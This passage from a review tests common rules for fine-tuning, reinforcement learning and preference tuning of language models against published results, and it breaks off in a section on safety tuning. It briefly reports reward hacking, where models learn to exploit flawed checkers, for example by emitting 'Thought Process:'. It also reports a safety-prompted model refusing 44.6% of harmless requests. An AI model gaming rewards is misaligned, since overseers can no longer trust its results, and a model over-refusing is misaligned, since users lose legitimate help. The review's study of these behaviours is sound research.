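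In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models for mathematics, code, commonsense questions or instruction following, and searched for the best learning rate for each method separately. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs.

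| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Best of the 12 rates tried | 20.5% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 20.7% |

The learning rate in the first row is the closest to 0.00005, the default in Hugging Face's Trainer. Someone who tested only near the default would find PiSSA about five points better than plain LoRA, while someone who tested only at 0.0011 would find it four points worse. When each method uses its best learning rate, all four score within a point of one another, about as much as repeated runs of the same method varied.

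The other models gave similar results. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another. On the larger models, the researchers tested plain LoRA and four variants. For Llama 2 7B, the gap between the best and worst was 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on code. For Llama 2 13B, it was 1.81 points on mathematics.

The methods need different learning rates partly because they start training with different weights. If the loss curves sharply around the starting point, a large step overshoots, so theory predicts that the best learning rate falls as curvature rises. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about a tenth as high. The relationship is looser for LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times the curvature, but its best learning rate was only 18 times lower.

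He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. Their results show how a low learning rate favors some variants over plain LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51% and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%, a difference of one question out of the 1,319 in the test.

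He and colleagues attribute the early gap to plain LoRA's small gradients. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger, so it makes progress even at a learning rate too low for plain LoRA. Raising plain LoRA's learning rate has much the same effect without a new method.

Many researchers who introduced LoRA variants would have missed this. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that used plain LoRA as a baseline. The researchers tried fewer than three learning rates for the baseline in 46 of those papers, and they varied its learning rate, batch size and rank in only one.

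Untuned settings can even make two opposite methods both look like improvements. PiSSA initializes its adapter from the largest singular components of the original weight matrix and MiLoRA from the smallest, yet both original papers reported gains on the same benchmarks. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran both methods on Llama 2 7B with a range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and each original paper had used a batch size that favored its own method. Plain LoRA had the highest score overall on mathematics.

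### Where a variant may still be worth using

Some variants kept a small advantage at particular ranks. On Gemma 3 1B, DoRA beat plain LoRA by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code at rank 8. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse at ranks of 32 and below, but 0.33 points better at rank 256. These are the largest differences from many comparisons, so chance probably inflated them. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, which beat plain LoRA by about 2% in its creators' tests. Those tests followed a thorough search of learning rates, so they are better evidence than most variants have.

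In the study by He and colleagues, the clearest exception was RaSA, which shares part of its correction between layers. With RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, it averaged 81.37 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, compared with 79.66 for plain LoRA. But the researchers trained each setting only once and reported the best test score from any of ten passes through the data, which favors lucky results. One task also appears to have only 71 questions, so 11 more correct answers on it would produce the whole gap.

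LoRA-GA also performed better with large batches. When the batch size rose to 256, plain LoRA's score on GSM8K fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA largely kept its score. The test fixed the learning rate at 0.00005, so a higher one might have prevented plain LoRA's drop. Someone who can do only one training run may still value a method that is less sensitive to its settings.

LoRA variants can take much more time and memory, though. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, plain LoRA took 4 hours 42 minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory. DoRA took 9 hours 19 minutes and 53 gigabytes, and RandLoRA took over 39 hours in its original form. Using the extra hours to try more learning rates with plain LoRA would probably help more.

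Raising the rank of plain LoRA from 8 to 128 added about 1 point on GSM8K and 3 points on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, which is more than switching to any variant added at rank 8. The same experiment casts doubt on the common advice to set α to twice the rank. At rank 128, plain LoRA scored 76.57% with α at 256, and 76.12% with α at 16 and a higher learning rate. With α at 256 and that higher learning rate, it scored 1.29%. The effects of α and the learning rate largely overlap, so changing one usually means retuning the other.

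### LoRA or full fine-tuning?

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss on small and medium-sized datasets. Low ranks kept up at first but then fell behind, as if the added matrices had reached their capacity.

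Baseten (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, found a similar pattern when training models to write clinical notes. LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks of 8 and above still matched it. Both companies have a commercial interest in fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' service uses LoRA. But the Thinking Machines study treated both methods fairly by giving each its own learning rate.

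That mattered because LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to results from 14 models put the ratio at 9.8. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA, which would make LoRA look worse than it is.

The evidence is less clear on whether changing the rank also requires a new learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and attributed this to dividing by the rank, r, in the LoRA formula. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes the best rate as shifting whenever the rank changes. The two sources may disagree because they scale the correction differently.

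The experiments also contradict the original LoRA paper's advice to add corrections only to the attention matrices, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. Many later papers followed this advice. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million trained weights did worse than LoRA with 240 million trained weights in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. The result was similar on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

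Two models with the same loss can still differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new patterns called intruder dimensions to the weight matrices. Models fine-tuned with LoRA forget less of their earlier training overall, but these patterns cause much of the forgetting that does occur. The researchers expect the patterns to build up over repeated fine-tuning, so a test of one round may miss the problem.

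### Large batches and gradient accumulation

One pass over 100,000 examples gives about 1,560 weight updates with a batch size of 64, and 195 with a batch size of 512. Many people believe small batches make training unstable, so if a large batch doesn't fit in memory, they use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights.

Marek and colleagues traced much of the apparent instability to Adam's β₂ setting, which people usually leave unchanged. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and β₂ controls how quickly old gradients fade from it. At the common value of 0.95, a batch's influence halves after about 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 examples with a batch size of 512 but only about 14 with a batch size of 1, so the average becomes erratic. To keep this half-life constant in examples, they raise β₂ to the power B*/B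 when the batch size changes from B to B*. Going from 512 to 1 changes β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.9999.

Researchers tested seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 in pretraining a model with 30 million weights, and searched for good optimizer settings at each size. The smallest batches gave the lowest loss and were least sensitive to badly chosen settings. The researchers also repeated an earlier study in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. After they rescaled the optimizer setting β₂, the small batches did as well as the large ones, so the original comparison had been unfair to small batches.

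The evidence from larger models is mixed. In a model with 124 million weights, Adam did equally well at batch sizes of 1 and 512 once the researchers had tuned the learning rates. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, a batch size of 1 did better than the baseline, but that baseline used OpenAI's settings for GPT-3, which Wen and colleagues had criticized as a weak baseline.

Marek's team fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and could reduce the batch size to 1 without gradient accumulation. The small batch also let them replace Adam with Adafactor, which stores far fewer numbers, and fine-tune all the weights with about as much memory as LoRA needs. They consider this a better trade-off than LoRA, which they tested only at rank 16.

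Very small batches can leave a processor idle, so Marek's team recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which may be a few thousand tokens on a single device. They recommend gradient accumulation only when several devices train copies of the same model and communication between them is the bottleneck.

Tests of LoRA also give little reason to make batches large. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on Gemma 3 1B began to fall at a batch size of 256, even after they tuned the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. But Lee and Lee argue that smaller is not always better. In their tests, batches could grow without reducing accuracy up to a size that depended much more on the amount of training data than on the LoRA rank or the model size. They suggest searching for a good batch size on a small model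 with a low rank, but with the full dataset.

There is no reliable formula for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. A common rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the new and old batch sizes, so going from 1 to 1,024 would raise it by a factor of 32. Marek's team found that a factor of about 3 worked better. For plain LoRA on Gemma 3 1B, a batch only eight times larger needed a learning rate three to six times higher.

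### New optimizers

Claims about new optimizers resemble those about LoRA variants. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW, a version of Adam, the speedups they were examining shrank, and they shrank again on larger models. In the tests with 30 million weights, Adam, Adafactor, a newer optimizer called Muon and even the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, reached similar losses with small batches, but the gaps grew with batch size. Testing with large batches can therefore also exaggerate a new optimizer's advantage.

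These experiments covered pretraining, so they provide little evidence about whether a new optimizer improves fine-tuning. Adafactor's memory savings are a more practical reason to change optimizers than a claimed speedup.

### Training only on the answers

Developers usually leave the prompt in each training example out of the loss, so the model learns to write the answer but not to predict the prompt. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic and English model, reports doing this "similarly to Alpaca", an earlier model from Stanford. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the practice, arguing that training on prompts wastes effort and can make a model memorize them.

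Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested the rule by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, with and without the requests in the loss. Including the requests raised the average score on 18 benchmark tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for all seven datasets. On AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose by 1.7 to 9.2 points for six datasets and fell by 0.1 points for the other.

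The abstract reports a gain of over 100% on AlpacaEval in the best case. The only gain that large in the main results was a rise from 4.4% to 9.8%. Meta's chat version of the model scored 79%.

The original model averaged 49.3 on the benchmarks before any of this training. Fine-tuning only on answers lowered the average to between 45.3 and 48.8, while including the requests gave averages between 47.5 and 49.6. So including the requests mostly limited the damage from fine-tuning. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model trained on short answers or few examples soon starts to memorize them. The benefit was largest when the requests were long, the answers short and the dataset small.

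Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Training software commonly averages the loss over all the tokens it counts. If a request is ten times as long as its answer, including the request reduces the answer's share of the loss to one eleventh, which could act like a lower learning rate for the answers. Tuning the learning rate separately for each version would help rule this out.

Later tests also found that leaving the requests out of the loss isn't always best. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 examples. The model averaged 39.4 with the requests in the loss and 38.7 without them. Excluding English and French, the scores were 31.8 and 29.7. This was a single comparison, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

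*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) is a broader study, covering five models, three datasets and five benchmarks. It varied the weights of requests and answers in the training loss, and the best models came from a low to moderate weight on requests and a moderate to high weight on answers. A small weight on requests is worth trying when the dataset is small and the answers are short. The choice seems to matter much less when the answers are long.

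### Do a thousand good examples suffice?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and called the result LIMA. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. Many people took this as a rule that a thousand good examples are enough.

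In a later test on a smaller model, Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately on LIMA's 1,030 examples and on each of six sets of about 3,000 to 13,500 examples. With the usual answer-only training, the LIMA version had the highest benchmark average. It won 33.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and only one of the other versions won more, at 36.2%. So a small, well-chosen dataset can compete with much larger ones.

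However, the LIMA version was still far behind Meta's chat model, which scored 79% but had much more training, including on human preferences. The seven datasets also differ in more than size. Two of them allow a fairer comparison because the same method selected 3,000 and 9,000 examples from one collection. The model trained on the larger set won 21.5% of comparisons instead of 13.4%, but its benchmark average was about a point lower. In this one pair of runs, more examples improved conversation but not general abilities.

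A thousand examples are less likely to be enough to teach a skill. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of mathematics examples from 5,000 to 395,000, accuracy on Gemma 3 1B kept improving with plain LoRA and with every variant they tested. But adding data isn't always the best way to improve accuracy. In experiments by He and colleagues, going from 100,000 to 395,000 examples at a fixed, low learning rate raised plain LoRA's GSM8K score from 70.13% to 74.60%. When they searched over learning rates, plain LoRA reached 75.51% with 100,000 examples. A developer who had tried only the low rate might have collected almost 300,000 more examples when a higher rate would have worked as well.

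### Verdicts on fine-tuning rules

The model sizes are numbers of weights.

| Rule | Models tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use a newer LoRA variant | 0.6 to 13 billion | Unsupported as a general rule; a few variants may add a point or two in particular settings |
| Search for a new learning rate when changing the method | 0.6 to 13 billion | Supported |
| Use LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | About 1 to 30 billion | Conditional: matches it on small and medium datasets, with enough rank and a learning rate about ten times higher |
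| Apply LoRA only to attention matrices | 8 and 30 billion | Unsupported |
| Use gradient accumulation to get larger batches | 30 million to 4 billion | Unsupported on one device; conditional on several |
| Switch to a newer optimizer for speed | Up to 1.3 billion | Conditional in pretraining, with small gains after tuning; untested in fine-tuning |
| Train only on the answers | Mostly 7 and 8 billion | Conditional: reasonable with long answers, often worse with short answers or few examples |
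| Use a thousand good examples | 7 and 65 billion | Conditional: can teach a conversational style, but more data helps with skills such as mathematics |

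## Which reinforcement-learning and preference-tuning tricks survive?

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good example answer for every request, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. Scoring is easy when a program can compare a number with an answer key or run the model's code. Researchers published many methods for this kind of training in 2025, but some of the most surprising results turned out to depend on one family of models or on a badly measured baseline.

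### How training on checkable answers works

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the better answers likelier and the worse ones less likely. The strength of each push depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

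If one of eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. The table compares advantages with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Correct answer, divided | Wrong answer, divided | Correct answer, undivided | Wrong answer, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
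| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Researchers disagree about whether to divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Division multiplies the advantages by 2 when half the answers are correct, but by about 3 when only one of eight is correct or only one is wrong. With one correct answer in a group of 64, it multiplies them by about 8. This gives more weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. The extra weight is defensible for hard questions, because a rare success is probably worth learning from. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division on the grounds that it introduces a bias. Division also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the only answer the checker accepts in a group of eight is wrong, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would.

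Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each answer. With averaging, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, which could encourage long wrong answers.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. DAPO, another variant, filters such groups out. The remaining groups overstate the model's success rate, because each contains at least one correct answer and so has a mean of at least 12.5%, compared with the true rate of 5%. This makes the baseline too high, so the correct answer gets too little credit. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as a systematic bias against hard questions and in favor of easy ones.

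### Testing the trained models again

Many of the published gains were measured on very small tests, such as the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing only the random seed could move a model's score on such tests by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware moved one AIME score by up to 8 points.

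They then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging scores over ten runs on the smallest tests. Several started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its much larger R1. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
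| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant gain. The team concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. The difference between DeepScaleR and FastCuRL is fairly small, though. FastCuRL scored higher on three of the six tests, and its 3.3-point deficit on AIME 2025 amounts to one problem.

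Reinforcement learning did more for models that had only been pretrained. Three recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. On AIME 2025, the same recipes produced scores between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% before reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert's team attributes this to overfitting to older tests. They may be right, but the models solved only about three of the 30 problems, which is too few for a precise comparison.

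Supervised fine-tuning also gave larger gains, which carried over better to new tests. But those models had learned from solutions written by larger models such as R1, so the comparison shows the value of a strong teacher as much as the value of supervised fine-tuning.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven widely shared papers reported for their models before training with scores from the models' developers or from Hochlehnert's retest. Several papers had reported a starting score that was much too low, and in some cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Much of the apparent improvement could then come from learning the test's answer format, which a better prompt or better sampling settings could achieve without training.

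These comparisons don't prove that the methods failed, because a better test setup might also have raised the trained models' scores. Finding out requires testing each model before and after training with the same improved setup. But a 20-point gain over a starting score that is 15 points too low doesn't show that the training taught the model much.

### Learning from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

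| Which answers got a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| Answers that matched a wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A random half of all answers | +21.4 points |
| Answers with something in the required box | +13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from the useless rewards, and some got worse. Shao's team also tested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that uses the model's most common answer in place of an answer key. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

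Part of the gain comes from a baseline that was measured too low. If the starting score was really 64.3%, as in Hochlehnert's retest, random rewards added about 6 points instead of 21, and the format reward made the model slightly worse. Shao's team also raised the model's score to 64.4% without any training, just by making it start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The model couldn't run the Python code it wrote, but before training it got 61% of questions right when it wrote code and only 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards mostly strengthened this existing habit, raising the share of answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%.

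It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen any habit, since they favor neither good nor bad answers on average. Shao's team suggested that the cause was clipping, a limit in GRPO that typically stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its old value in one update. A token at 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 85% has no effective upper limit, because 120% of 85% is more than 100%. Random rewards could therefore favor whatever the model was already likely to write. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO moved toward the choice that was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not.

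Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when they turned clipping off. Shao's team had also seen some runs improve without clipping, but only by chance, while others got worse. Both findings come from small numbers of very noisy runs, so the role of clipping is still unsettled.

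### Had the models seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had memorized much of MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of questions and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions.

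Wu's team then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards gave unstable and marginal gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Shao's own results are consistent with this. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but no useless reward added more than 4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data was collected.

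A 2026 follow-up supports the memory explanation for Qwen but shows that it is incomplete. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues examined a Qwen model that Shao's team had trained with useless rewards. They traced the recall of memorized answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated tests by amplifying or weakening particular neurons there. They found no such mechanism in Llama. But Qwen also improved slightly on the clean LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan's team suspects that the model had learned to present its solutions better.

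Chen's team had already reported gains from random rewards outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, including a rise from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 for a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's answers. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because the team acknowledges that both the original Llama and R1 showed signs of having seen MATH-500. The starting score of 65.6% is also suspiciously low. Hochlehnert's team measured 84.9% for a much smaller model of the same kind when it could write up to 32,768 tokens, while Chen's team allowed 8,192 during training. If Chen's team used a similarly short limit in testing, the model may have improved only by learning to finish its answers within that limit.

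*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can work without leaked questions. The experiment used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public. One version was saved at the end of general pretraining and the other slightly later, after the model had started on a more selective mix of data. Both trained on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what the models could already almost do.

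In another experiment, Mao's team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

Random rewards are still not a useful training method. When the later OLMo version trained on answers from the earlier one, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain across all 16 was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained almost nothing on average. A developer could find the best run only by testing all 16 on questions with known answers, and could have used those answers to give correct rewards instead.

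Checking for leaked test questions before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can also give misleading results. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports experiments that added test questions to the pretraining data and then continued training on clean data. The inflated scores faded, sometimes almost to zero, but fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data brought the leaked answers back. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar clean tests. A gain after reinforcement learning can therefore include both real improvement and memorized answers.

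The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a control run with useless rewards, such as random ones. The control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial and requires one more training run. If a method beats the untrained model by 20 points but the random-reward run by only 3, the 20-point gain is much weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

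### How accurate does the checker have to be?

Some researchers have concluded from results like these that rewards don't need to be very accurate. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several surprising claims about reinforcement learning and links the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

For random mistakes, theory gives a simple prediction. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, learning slows by a factor of

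J = 1 − a − b

A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates, so the model should learn at 70% of the usual speed. Coin-toss rewards have a J of 0, so any gain from them is puzzling.

The studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* broadly fit this prediction, but some models tolerate more reward errors than others. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, versus 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

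The number of mistakes a checker makes matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. In one controlled experiment with arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

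### Faster, or better in the end?

Even with a clean test and a sound checker, it is easy to misjudge a trick by stopping too early. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, addresses this by fitting a curve to each training run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which its authors have since updated, gives the formula as

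score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The ceiling is the score that training approaches in the long run. The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. The table shows three invented recipes that all start at 20%, with B set to 1.

| Recipe | Score after 1,000 hours | Score after 9,000 hours |
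|---|---|---|
| Original: ceiling 60%, midpoint 1,000 hours | 40% | 56% |
| Faster: ceiling 60%, midpoint 500 hours | 47% | 58% |
| Higher ceiling: ceiling 70%, midpoint 2,000 hours | 37% | 61% |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000 hours would choose the faster recipe and reject the one that eventually wins.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that most of the disputed details, including how to normalize advantages, average the loss and order the questions, mainly changed how fast the model improved. The argument about dividing by the standard deviation therefore matters less than it seems. Other choices raised the performance that training could eventually reach, such as leaving out groups whose answers all got the same reward and computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it but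 slowed early progress, so a short test would miss their benefit. Model size mattered most, and a larger model overtook one with 8 billion weights using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The researchers combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. They used the early stages of a run of 100,000 processor hours to predict its final score, and the prediction was close. This is good evidence for the curve-fitting method. The rankings of individual tricks are less certain, because few other groups can afford to replicate them.

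Smaller studies suggest that many tricks depend on the setup. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested popular techniques one at a time and found that most were sensitive to the model, the data, the type of reward and the training settings. For example, ignoring answers that hit the length limit helped on problems with short or medium solutions but did little on those needing very long ones. The paper also reported better results than GRPO or DAPO from combining just two techniques, one of which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group.

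*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) went further and dropped most of the tricks. Other teams had trained small reasoning models in several stages, changing the settings along the way. *JustRL* used one stage with fixed settings and about half the compute of more elaborate methods. It started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model that Hochlehnert's team had used as a baseline and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28% to 58%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. That gain is far too large to be explained by random seeds. It also shows that the weak results in Hochlehnert's retest were due to the particular recipes tested, not to a limit of the starting model.

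When He's team added back two common tricks, a penalty for long answers and a checker that accepts more answer formats, performance appeared to get worse. They suggest that both tricks made the model settle too early on a narrow range of solutions. The checker result is surprising because *Checking the Checkers* found that correcting wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Either result may hold only for its own setup. He's team tested only two models, each with 1.5 billion weights and descended from Qwen, so their recipe is a strong baseline for small models but has not yet been shown to work more generally.

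### Preference tuning and DPO

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers train on preferences between answers instead. The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback is PPO, which has the model write new answers and learn from their predicted rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no new answers and minimizes one formula over existing pairs:

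loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π(good) and π(bad) are the model's probabilities of giving the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even as its loss improves, because the loss depends only on how that answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Before training, both answers are as likely as under the reference model, and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

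DPO is simpler and needs less memory than PPO, but it learns only from answers somebody has already collected. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better on dialogue and programming tasks once they had tuned it properly, for instance by using large batches. Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found PPO ahead, but by at most 2.5 points on mathematics and 1.2 on general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up to 8 points. A team with limited time would probably gain more from checking its data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

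Like LoRA, DPO has dozens of variants. Some drop the comparison with the starting model, some change how the loss treats long answers, and some merge preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compared a range of them under common conditions. Two of the merged methods did worse at first, but caught up with DPO when given a separate supervised stage and a setting like β. Whether a method compared two answers with each other or scored each one separately mattered more than the exact formula. Much of the supposed difference between methods came from unequal treatment, as it did with LoRA.

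### Verdicts on training tricks

| Trick | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with correct, checkable rewards | Supported for pretrained models; conditional for small models already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, where some recipes added nothing measurable |
| Divide advantages by the group's standard deviation | Unsupported as a way to reach a better final score; it mainly changes the speed |
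| Train with random or incorrect rewards | Unsupported as a training method, but useful as a control |
| Train on a single example or on the model's majority vote | Conditional: worked on Qwen2.5 models and often failed on others |
| Accept an imperfect checker | Conditional: often tolerable if the mistakes are random, dangerous if the model can learn to cause them |
| Leave out groups with identical rewards | Conditional: raised the ceiling in the largest study |
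| Use larger batches and allow longer answers | Conditional: raised the ceiling in the largest study but slowed early progress |
| Train in several stages with changing settings | Unsupported for models with 1.5 billion weights |
| Penalize long answers | Unsupported for accuracy, though it may save money by shortening answers |
| Use PPO instead of DPO | Conditional: slightly better in 2024 tests when well tuned, but more expensive |
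| Use a newer relative of DPO | Unsupported as a general rule |

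## Which safety-tuning rules have been tested?

Safety tuning trains a model to behave honestly and to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Developers use the same methods as for other fine-tuning, but the results are harder to measure because the model can fail either by helping someone do harm or by refusing a harmless question like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

### Why one score isn't enough

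A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), Gemma 3 1B with a long safety prompt gave unsafe answers to only 4.6% of harmful requests, but it also refused 44.6% of harmless ones.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, combines the two rates in a harmonic mean:

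combined score = 2ab / (a + b)

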